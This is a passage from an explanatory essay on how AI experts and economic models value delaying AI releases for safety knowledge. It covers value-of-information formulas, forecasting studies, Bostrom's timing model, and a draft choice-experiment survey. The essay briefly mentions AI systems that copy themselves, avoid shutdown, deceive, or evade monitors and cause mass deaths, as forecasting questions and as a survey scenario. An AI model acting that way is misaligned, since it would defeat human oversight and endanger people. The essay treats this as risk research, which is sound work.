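The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question because they can check a prediction about the panel in 2030 and reward accuracy, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". One of them, Ezra Karger, added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so the problem did not greatly affect the results. These points are fair, but the 23 percent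 is still not the probability experts gave to rapid progress. titotal suggested asking experts for both their own belief and a prediction about the panel.

The same confusion could arise over delay. An expert who would accept a twelve-month delay but expects colleagues to accept three months could give either number if the question were long and complicated. A researcher who reported the answer as the expert's own view might then understate that view by a factor of four.

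### The missing question

None of these surveys required respondents to choose between a release now and a release a stated number of months later with a stated amount of new safety knowledge. No other published survey of AI experts appears to have done so.

Combining the existing results would not show how experts trade AI delay against safety knowledge. The fall in risk from Saeri and colleagues and the preferred speed from Grace and colleagues came from different people, two years apart, who were asked about different policies. Even when the same economists supplied every part of a discount rate, most recommended a rate that did not follow from their own figures. For AI delay, a researcher would need to ask each expert about both their beliefs about the test and their choice about the wait in the same survey.

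## Forecasters asked which findings would change their minds

Researchers can calculate how long experts should wait for a test instead of asking how long they would. They need to know how likely the expert thinks each outcome is, how good or bad it would be, and what would be lost by delaying. Economists call this value-of-information analysis. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the mathematics in a 1961 book on statistics for business decisions, and the engineer Ronald Howard developed it further in 1966.

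### What an answer is worth

If *u*(*a*, *θ*) is the value of decision *a* when the truth is *θ*, the expected value of perfect information is

$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E_\theta\left[u(a,\theta)\right]$$

The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then decides. The second is the best average result for someone who has to decide without it. Real tests make mistakes, so analysts also calculate the expected value of sample information, which is the gain from seeing a test result *s* that may be wrong:

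$$\text{EVSI} = E_s\left[\max_a E_{\theta \mid s}\left[u(a,\theta)\right]\right] - \max_a E_\theta\left[u(a,\theta)\right]$$

Neither value can be negative, because a person can always ignore the answer. Both exclude any losses from getting the answer, so dividing either one by the loss from a year's delay gives the longest wait, in years, worth accepting.

Suppose a regulator thinks an AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Launching a safe system is worth +100, launching a dangerous one is worth −400, never launching is worth 0, and each year of delay subtracts 10. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 on average. With perfect information, the regulator would launch the system only if it was safe, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average. The information adds 40, so it justifies a delay of up to four years.

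Now suppose the only available test catches half of dangerous systems and wrongly flags a tenth of safe ones.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance the system is then dangerous | Average value of launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14% | 36% | −79 |
| Clean | 86% | 6% | +71 |

The regulator would launch after a clean result and hold the system back after a flag. That policy is worth 0.86 × 71, or about 61, which is 11 more than launching now. The test therefore justifies a delay of about 1.1 years. The test has value only because a flag raises the chance of danger above 20 percent, where launching is no longer worthwhile.

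A slightly worse test could be worth nothing. If it caught only 20 percent of dangerous systems and still flagged 10 percent of safe ones, a flag would raise the chance of danger to just 18 percent, and the regulator would launch anyway. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) traces the general point to Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who observed in 1984 that the first small amount of information is almost always worth nothing.

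Above that level the value rises steeply. With the same rate of false alarms, a test that catches 30 percent of dangerous systems is worth 3, and one that catches 90 percent is worth 27, nine times as much. In the earlier example about small probabilities, catching three times as many dangerous systems justified only three times the wait, because that test never flagged a safe system. Researchers who want to know whether experts respond enough to a better test therefore also have to tell them the rate of false alarms.

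### When higher stakes make a test worthless

One might expect people to wait longer for a test when more is at stake. In the worked example that is true only up to a point:

| Loss from launching a dangerous system | Best decision without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Launch | 10 | 0 |
| 400 | Launch | 40 | 11 |
| 900 | Either | 90 | 36 |
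| 1,400 | Hold back | 90 | 11 |
| 4,000 | Hold back | 90 | 0 |

The regulator would launch even after a flag if the loss were 100, but at a loss of 4,000 it would hold the system back even after a clean result, because a 6 percent chance of disaster is still far too high. The test matters most between these losses, where the regulator is close to undecided.

With these numbers, the scope tests that economists use to check surveys can be misleading. Suppose researchers told one group of experts that the loss would be 400 and another that it would be 1,400. Both groups should value the test at 11. A researcher who saw the same value from both groups would probably diagnose scope insensitivity, even though every expert had answered correctly.

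The options a survey offers also affect its results. Someone who expects a loss of 4,000 values launching now at −310. If the only options are "release now" and "wait for the test, then decide", this person should accept a wait of up to 31 years, since 31 years of delay, at a loss of 10 a year, is no worse than launching today. The researcher would then record a willingness to wait decades for a test that is worth nothing to the respondent. A third option, never releasing the system, would let respondents show that they wanted to stop the launch and had no use for the result.

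### Irreversible decisions

Waiting for information is most valuable when a decision can't be reversed. Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel, showed this with Anthony Fisher in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Their examples were environmental. A government that puts off building a dam can still build it next year, but it can't undo the flooding of a valley. If it expects to learn more about the valley later, comparing today's average costs and benefits will make building now look better than it is.

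Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. In the worked example, assume the regulator will learn within a year whether the system is safe, but only if it stays off the market. An analyst who overlooks this compares 50 from launching now with 40 from launching a year later, and recommends launching now. An analyst who allows for it knows that the regulator will launch next year only if the system is safe, so waiting is worth 90 − 10 = 80. The quasi-option value is 80 − 40 = 40.

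Perfect information before a launch is worth less if the company can undo the launch. Suppose the company could withdraw a dangerous system early enough to limit the loss to 50. The information would then be worth only 5, or six months of delay. A company can switch off a system that runs on its own computers, though it can't reverse the harm already done. If it has published the system for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. An expert's answer about delay will therefore depend on which kind of release they have in mind.

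Arrow, Fisher and Henry also assumed that knowledge arrives while people wait, so their argument doesn't apply to dangers that show up only when a technology is used. Delay can do irreversible harm too, and models of optimal delay are meant to weigh that harm against the gain from learning.

### Searching for the findings that matter

To apply any of this, researchers need probabilities from real people. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which people said how much various discoveries would change their estimate of the danger from AI.

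For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In about an hour, each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that estimate a lot. The team turned these suggestions into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team used their answers, with help from colleagues who stood in for experts, to choose 13 for longer study. Eleven experts then each rated three or six of the 13.

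Among questions to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites. This suggests that interviews are a good way to find out which discoveries matter to people. The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from doing things like voting, travelling or reaching their money. It ranked first because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Among the experts, the second-ranked question for 2030 was one that the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the list.

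The experts' most informative question was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a highly capable AI system that met tests of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. A regulator deciding about a release this year can't wait that long for the answer.

The sceptic who called both a 1 percent and a 25 percent risk "too damn high" took part in the institute's other project, an adversarial collaboration. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI debated online and in video calls for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried participants a median of 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone was persuaded. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance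 that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, and half of those who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing political and public attention to AI risk.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 discoveries that might change people's minds by 2030. One of the best for narrowing the disagreement concerned the question of whether outside testers would find an AI system that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

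That is a small effect, but people who disagree so strongly can't expect much more from a single question. Jhrosenberg and colleagues point out that if such people knew of a question that would settle the matter, they would already disagree less. Sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently believe there is more than a 10 percent chance of a finding that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

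The same finding would affect the two groups very differently. The median sceptic gave it a 1 percent chance. The sceptics' median risk estimate was 1 percent if it happened and 0.1 percent if it did not, while the worried group's medians were 25 and 23 percent. A test for this ability would therefore mainly inform the sceptics, who think the finding is unlikely, which is a reason to include them in any survey about how long to wait for such a test.

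For each group, one of the most informative discoveries would be that its peers had changed their minds. The worried group's median estimate would fall to 6 percent if respected alignment researchers changed theirs, and the sceptics would respond to a change of mind among other superforecasters. This makes sense if those peers would change their minds only in response to strong new evidence, but a regulator can't obtain such a finding by delaying a release to run a particular test.

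### Changed beliefs and better decisions

Both projects use the term "value of information", but they measure something different from what Raiffa and Schlaifer defined. Their measure is how far a person expects their own forecast to move. If *p* is the current estimate of the risk, *c* the chance that an event happens, and *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> the estimates if it does and doesn't happen, the value of the question is

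$$c\,D(q_1,p) + (1-c)\,D(q_0,p)$$

where

$$D(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers divide the result by its maximum, the value a person would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. In the adversarial collaboration, the single best question scored about 5 percent of this maximum for the median participant in the worried group and 10 percent for the median sceptic.

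Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that an AI system will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28 percent if that happened and fall to 15.7 percent if it did not. The question scores about 2 percent of the maximum.

On the same scale, the imperfect test in the worked example scores 13 percent. Its score is the same whether launching a dangerous system would lose 400, 900 or 4,000, but its value to the regulator is 11, 36 and 0 respectively. If the regulator held Alice's beliefs, with the original payoffs of +100 and −400, Alice's question would be worth 14, because one answer would stop the launch and the other would allow it. So a question that scores 2 percent can be worth a longer delay than one that scores 13 percent.

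To convert one measure into the other, researchers would have to ask what somebody could do differently after each answer, how good or bad the results would be, and what would be lost by waiting for the answer. For example, a finding that raised the "too damn high" sceptic's estimate from 1 to 25 percent would score very highly on the institute's scale without changing the policy the sceptic wanted.

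A regulator would also need forecasts that isolate the effect of an event, such as a six-month pause in AI development. Most participants seem to have estimated the risk in a world where the event had happened, allowing for everything else the event would reveal about that world. The worried group's median risk was 9 percent if the pause happened and about 22 percent if it did not. That difference of about 13 points may include more than the effect of the pause itself, because a world that managed to agree on a pause would probably be more careful in other ways too.

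The same ambiguity may explain a surprising result about testing. Learning whether governments would require tests before companies deploy AI models had no value for the median person in either group. A testing law might lower the risk, but politicians passing it might also be a sign that AI had become more alarming, and the two effects could cancel out. The question was only about the law, so the result does not show that these people would ignore what the tests found.

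### Forecasts that depend on test results

In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked with the institute on a pilot study that more closely resembles a release decision. They asked eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. They then asked for the same forecast assuming that AI systems had achieved particular results in evaluations of their research ability.

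| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The result would remove most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. An official who trusted the experts would learn almost nothing from it about the chance of such a speed-up. An official who trusted the superforecasters would more than double their estimate, but should wait for the result only if a decision depended on whether the chance was closer to 8 or 18 percent.

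Both groups thought they would learn little from AI scoring above human performance on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected this by 2027. Even a difficult, well-designed test may not be worth a delay if everyone is confident of the result.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent for each event, while the experts' was above 18 percent. Assuming that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast did not close this gap. Evaluations might therefore reduce disagreement about what AI systems can do but not about how much harm would follow, which is mainly what a delay is meant to prevent.

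METR describes the results as only suggestive because the sample was small and some participants may have understood the definitions differently. The forecasts are also more than a year old, and several of the research abilities they cover have been improving quickly.

### How people choose information in the laboratory

Even experts with sensible probabilities may not give a test the value the formula implies. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, studied how people value imperfect information that could guide their decisions. Their subjects responded too little to increases in accuracy, so they undervalued the best sources. They also overvalued information that might give them certainty. Both mistakes came mainly from how people revised their beliefs, and how strongly someone revised them was unrelated to signs of mathematical aptitude. AI experts may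 therefore make the same mistakes even if they are good at mathematics.

In the worked example, a test that catches 27.5 percent of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one is worth 11, the same as the test that catches half and wrongly flags a tenth of safe ones. Ambuehl and Li's findings suggest that people would prefer the first test, because a flag from it proves danger. If a survey says a test would "settle the question", experts may accept a longer delay partly because they like certainty. But such a test is also the most accurate one possible, and people undervalue accuracy, so it's hard to say whether the stated wait would be too long or too short.

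An AI expert would also have to judge what a new test adds to the ones a developer has already run. Guan (2024), in *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*, found that people are bad at this kind of comparison. Subjects had to guess whether an object drawn at random from ten triangles and ten circles was a triangle or a circle. Before guessing, they chose between two pairs of clues that had one clue in common. They picked the more useful pair only 56 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. When Guan merged each pair into a single clue with the same content, subjects chose correctly 77 percent of the time.

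The subjects used the clues well once they had them, making the best possible guess 85 percent of the time. They chose clues badly because they tended to ignore the shared clue and compare only the other two. An expert who did the same might accept a six-month delay for a second deception test that catches the same systems as the first. Researchers could make this less likely by stating the combined result. For example, they could say that existing tests catch 50 percent of deceptive systems and that adding the new one would raise this to 55 percent.

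Laboratory studies disagree about whether people want information they can't use. In another experiment in the same thesis, Guan, Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel found that subjects avoided informative clues that could not improve their choices, apparently because the clues took effort to process. But *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments in which people sought information that seemed important, held their attention or promised good news, even when no decision depended on it. The results may differ because people have little interest in the triangles and circles used in the first experiment. AI experts care whether AI systems deceive people, so curiosity is more likely than boredom to distort their answers. Some might also be keener on tests that they expect to bring good news.

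### Whose probabilities, and whose values

The calculated delay depends heavily on whose probabilities are used. With the payoffs of the worked example and the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12 percent, perfect information would justify a delay of about two and a half weeks, and the imperfect test would justify none. With the worried group's estimate of 20 percent, perfect information would justify eight years and the imperfect test 3.2 years. Averaging the two estimates gives about 10 percent, which returns the delay for perfect information to the original four years, a figure that neither group's own estimate supports.

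Individual estimates aren't very stable either. In the conditional trees study, the superforecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.25 percent in July 2023 to 0.94 percent in early 2024, mostly because two people raised theirs about fourfold. They could have changed their minds because of events in those months or because they had thought through more scenarios. Some forecasters also initially gave a higher chance to an event and extinction both happening than to extinction happening at all, which is impossible. The researchers asked them to revise these answers, which made the answers consistent but not necessarily accurate. Most research on forecasting skill covers predictions up to two years ahead, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to predictions about 2100.

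Even with better probabilities, researchers would still have to choose the payoffs. The values of +100, −400 and 10 in the worked example are invented, and halving the loss assigned to a year's delay would double every acceptable wait. Researchers would have to get these numbers from officials, the public or a stated-preference survey, so value-of-information analysis can't fully replace such a survey. But it does make it easy to get the probabilities from experts and the values from the public.

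Researchers can check whether a test matters to an expert without asking for numbers. They can ask what the expert would recommend if the test flagged the system and if it did not. An expert who gives the same recommendation both times has no use for the result in this decision. If that expert still says society should wait a year for it, they are either curious about the answer, in favour of the delay for its own sake, or mistaken about what the test could change.

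## Models that calculate how long to delay AI

To calculate an acceptable delay, a regulator needs to know how much society would lose from waiting and from a catastrophe. A few researchers have built models that estimate these losses using death rates, economic growth and the value governments place on a life. If the models were reliable, there would be no need to survey experts about how long to wait.

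### Superintelligence as a risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to having surgery for a fatal disease. A better surgeon may turn up later, but the patient may die while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure ageing and most diseases. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

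These people have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Someone who only wanted to live as long as possible would therefore prefer an immediate launch to no launch at all if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be today's yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a rate *r*, so a launch after *t* years gives an expected remaining life of

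$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\frac{1-p_0e^{-rt}}{m_1}$$

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, allowing for the chance that they die first and the chance that the launch kills them. *E* is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting shortens the average life.

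Suppose the risk from launching AI is 20 percent and each year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, or about two percentage points in the first year. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch, so waiting would deprive about 2 percent of people of that outcome. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

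| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right-hand corner. A reader who rebuilt the model found that it should be about 31.4, and the formula confirms this.)

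The column for a 50 percent risk shows why both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, people die faster than the system gets safer, so there is no point in waiting. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until it reaches about 1 percent, which takes less than two years. The longest delay, nearly ten years, comes when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

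After the 9.4-year delay in the table, the risk at launch would still be 19 percent. Launching is worthwhile in the model despite this high risk because a successful launch would give each survivor many extra years of life.

These delays make the system safer, but nobody learns anything from them, because everyone in the model knows the risk from the start. Choosing such a delay is therefore not quite the same as being willing to wait for knowledge. A later version of Bostrom's model comes closer. In it, the initial risk could be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, and nobody knows which. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing. A survey that asks for a single number of months can't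 record such a plan, because an expert might want to wait three months after a run of passes and five years after a run of failures.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system is built, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. If he is right, an expert's answer about delay should depend heavily on whether the system already exists.

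### Do future people count?

In a discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. For instance, they want their children to be happy, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he thought the two might roughly cancel out.

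Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom said that he was working out what one moral view implies, not stating his complete view. He added that governments spend little on people who may live in the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

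Habryka is right about that difference, and it greatly affects the results. Another reader changed the model so that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and by the formula the risk at launch falls from 19 to 6 percent. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years. With this change, an immediate launch was not the best choice in any of the cases in Bostrom's table. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that someone who counts all possible future people equally should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point.

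How much people care about future generations is partly a factual question that a survey could help answer. One participant in the discussion cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But people may answer differently when they have to accept a delay to prevent extinction.

Other readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He agrees that this matters, and writes that it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years. But he doesn't estimate the probability of such a breakthrough, so his main results assume it won't happen.

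### Learning from tests or learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may turn out to be very harmful, and some sectors that adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that the technology is safe. In their example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 percent, and if it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to occur. The estimated chance of danger falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

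In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a few sectors should adopt the technology first and the others should follow at an increasing pace, with the last switching after about 40 years. If the technology adds 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth instead of 0.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, a more beneficial superintelligence is usually a reason to launch sooner, because a failed launch kills everyone no matter how good a successful one would have been.

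Acemoglu and Lensman based their starting figure of 20 percent on a survey of AI experts. They doubled the experts' median estimate of existential risk, about 10 percent, to allow for lesser harms. Using 5 percent in their formula instead brings full adoption forward by about 20 years.

They also assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) considers the opposite case, in which harms appear only when people use a system, so society learns nothing about them while the system is kept off the market.

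Gans's model has two periods. Using the AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, and if it is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Let *μ* be the chance that it is harmful and *δ* the weight on the second period. If everyone uses the AI in the first period, any harm comes to light and the regulator withdraws it. Immediate release is then worth

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

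With invented values of *b* = 1, *d* = 5, *δ* = 0.9 and *μ* = 30 percent, the first period loses 0.5 on average. But the regulator learns whether to continue, which is worth 0.63, so the total is 0.13 and release is worthwhile. (For these values, release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 32 percent. Gans's manuscript has a minus sign where there should be a plus when it rearranges the formula, which would raise the limit to 46 percent.)

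If tests can reveal the same harm during the first period, while the AI stays off the market, waiting is worth 0.63 because the regulator learns just as much without the loss. So the regulator should release the AI at once if people can learn only from use, but wait if they can learn from tests, even though the benefits, damage and chance of harm are the same in both cases. Waiting for imperfect tests is better only if they have more than about a 54 percent chance of revealing a harm that exists.

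The case for releasing a system to learn from its use is weaker if nobody can withdraw it. In the example, the regulator should then keep it off the market altogether. Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, but a mildly pessimistic one may still allow a limited release to learn.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans mentions the effect of AI on students' motivation, which laboratory tests could easily miss because it depends on how schools and students adapt. Researchers can look for deception in a model without millions of users, though they may miss some of it. People can't learn from a disaster that leaves nobody to correct the mistake. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that developers would have to get the goals of a sufficiently powerful AI right on the first critical attempt. Acemoglu and Lensman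 accept that early adoption may help society learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

A survey question that offers "six months' delay for test results" presupposes Acemoglu and Lensman's position in this disagreement. An expert who agrees with Gans would refuse the delay, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that this expert cares little about safety knowledge. To avoid this, the researcher would have to ask how likely the tests are to reveal each kind of harm and what people would learn from a limited release.

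### What is a life worth?

Economists can also express the danger in money. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that US government agencies typically use to value one life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

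How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that half. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year. The recommended share falls to 8.3 percent if a life is valued at $5 million and rises to 20.2 percent if it is valued at $15 million. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the recommended share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

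Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk, so the strongest conclusion the model supports is that substantial spending would be worthwhile if it worked reasonably well.

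Many estimates of the value of life rely on the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs, but others come from contingent valuation, a type of stated-preference survey. The US Environmental Protection Agency's long-standing figure combines 26 estimates, five of them from such surveys. Jones's calculation is therefore subject to the problems of these surveys, such as answers that vary little with the size of the risk. Most estimates also involve small risks, and a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a chance 100 times as large. Jones's full model allows for this by making each dollar more valuable as people have fewer left to spend.

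Jones's results concern spending, so converting them into an acceptable delay requires an estimate of what waiting costs. If a year's delay costs each American 1 percent of output, or $850, then avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth a delay of about 118 years, ignoring discounting. But if Bostrom is right that superintelligence would end most deaths, each year of delay carries a 2.5 percent chance of dying, which costs $250,000 at the same value of life, and the acceptable delay falls to less than five months. The value of life does not affect this second result because it multiplies both the gain and the loss.

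The acceptable delay therefore depends heavily on whether AI would mainly make people richer or mainly keep them alive. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. They find that the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk of extinction, even if it were already low. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop the AI at all. They assume that wealth can bring only a limited amount of well-being, so people who are already very rich gain little from becoming richer. Without that limit, enough growth could outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a lot to lower it. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, which fits Bostrom's results.

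### If a rival may launch first

Most of these calculations assume that nobody else will launch while the decision-maker waits. Economists call the right to invest later a real option, and competition reduces its value because a rival may act first.

In the earlier example of quasi-option value, launching now was worth 50 and waiting a year for a perfect answer was worth 80. Now suppose there is a chance *c* that a rival launches an equally risky, untested system during the year. Society gets only 50 if that happens, so waiting is worth

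$$80(1-c) + 50c$$

If *c* is 90 percent, this comes to 53, and the gain from waiting falls from 30 to 3. If the rival's system is twice as likely to be dangerous, its launch is worth nothing on average, and waiting is better only if *c* is below 37.5 percent.

A company that earns nothing if it comes second faces the same limit of 37.5 percent, even when the rival's system is no more dangerous than its own. If *c* is 50 percent, launching now is in the company's interest, but society would gain if it waited. Acemoglu and Lensman find that even without a race, companies would adopt a risky technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing the technology's use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

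Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates such leads at a few months. A longer pause would require an agreement or a law, and he lists many ways it could backfire. Some countries might cheat, work might move to the military, or better chips and algorithms might accumulate and make progress more abrupt once the pause ended. An expert who rejects a one-year delay may expect one of these outcomes and still think the safety knowledge is worth a year's wait.

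### Beliefs and values in the calculation

Experts' published estimates of the danger can serve directly as inputs to Bostrom's formula. The table shows the resulting delays for four yearly rates of safety progress.

| Estimate of the danger | Risk falls 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics in the adversarial collaboration) | none | none | none | none |
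| 5% (a median among AI researchers) | none | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% (worried participants in the collaboration) | none | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 25% (AI safety leaders) | none | 2.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

The match is approximate, because most of these people were estimating the risk over the whole century and may already have allowed for future safety work. But the table shows that people who agree on the size of the risk can reach very different delays if they disagree about how fast safety work reduces it. Nobody has measured that rate, and AI surveys have mostly asked about the size of the risk.

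The risk, the rate of safety progress, the chance that tests reveal a harm and the chance that a rival launches first are all beliefs about facts. Other inputs concern how much people care about different outcomes, and they change the answer just as much. Bostrom's results for two cases show this, with each row of the table keeping the assumptions above it:

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
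|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | none |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | none |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

The third row mixes a belief about what life would be like with a judgement of how good that life would be. The 3 percent in the second row is a rate of pure time preference. The economists in Drupp and colleagues' survey gave a median rate of 0.5 percent. With that rate and the second row's other assumptions, the best choice is to launch at once rather than after 29 years.

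Bostrom took the figure in the last row from health economists, who estimate how people value extra years of life by asking them to choose between hypothetical lifespans. This is also a stated-preference method, and its results can be badly wrong when people answer on someone else's behalf. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health, and the people who answered for them underestimated this reluctance. AI experts who say how long everyone should wait would similarly be guessing what billions of other people prefer.

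## A choice experiment for AI experts, worked through

Models of optimal delay require an estimate of how bad a disaster would be compared with a year's wait, and a choice experiment could supply one. The illustrative design below follows the advice of Johnston and colleagues where possible. Nobody has run this survey, and the predicted answers are based on the invented payoffs from the earlier worked example.

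### The scenario and the choices

Experts first read about a system that a developer has finished but not released, including what people could do with it and what "dangerous" means. A dangerous system might, for instance, be one that would evade its monitors and cause at least a million deaths. An outside laboratory can test the system. If the test flags it, the regulator will ban it, and if the result is clean, the developer will release it. Experts then say what the regulator should require, answering on behalf of everyone affected, not just themselves.

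| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Delay before the decision | 1, 4, 12 or 36 months |
| Dangerous systems the test catches | 30, 50, 70 or 90 in 100 |
| Safe systems it wrongly flags | 2, 5, 10 or 20 in 100 |
| Rival developers | also wait, or carry on |

The survey uses numbers for its levels because Johnston and colleagues advise against labels such as "high" and "medium" unless respondents know what they mean. It includes no perfect test because people tend to overvalue certainty. The delays are far apart because experts' beliefs can imply delays of anywhere from a few days to several years.

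These levels make 128 different plans and 8,128 possible pairs. Each expert sees ten pairs in random order, such as this one:

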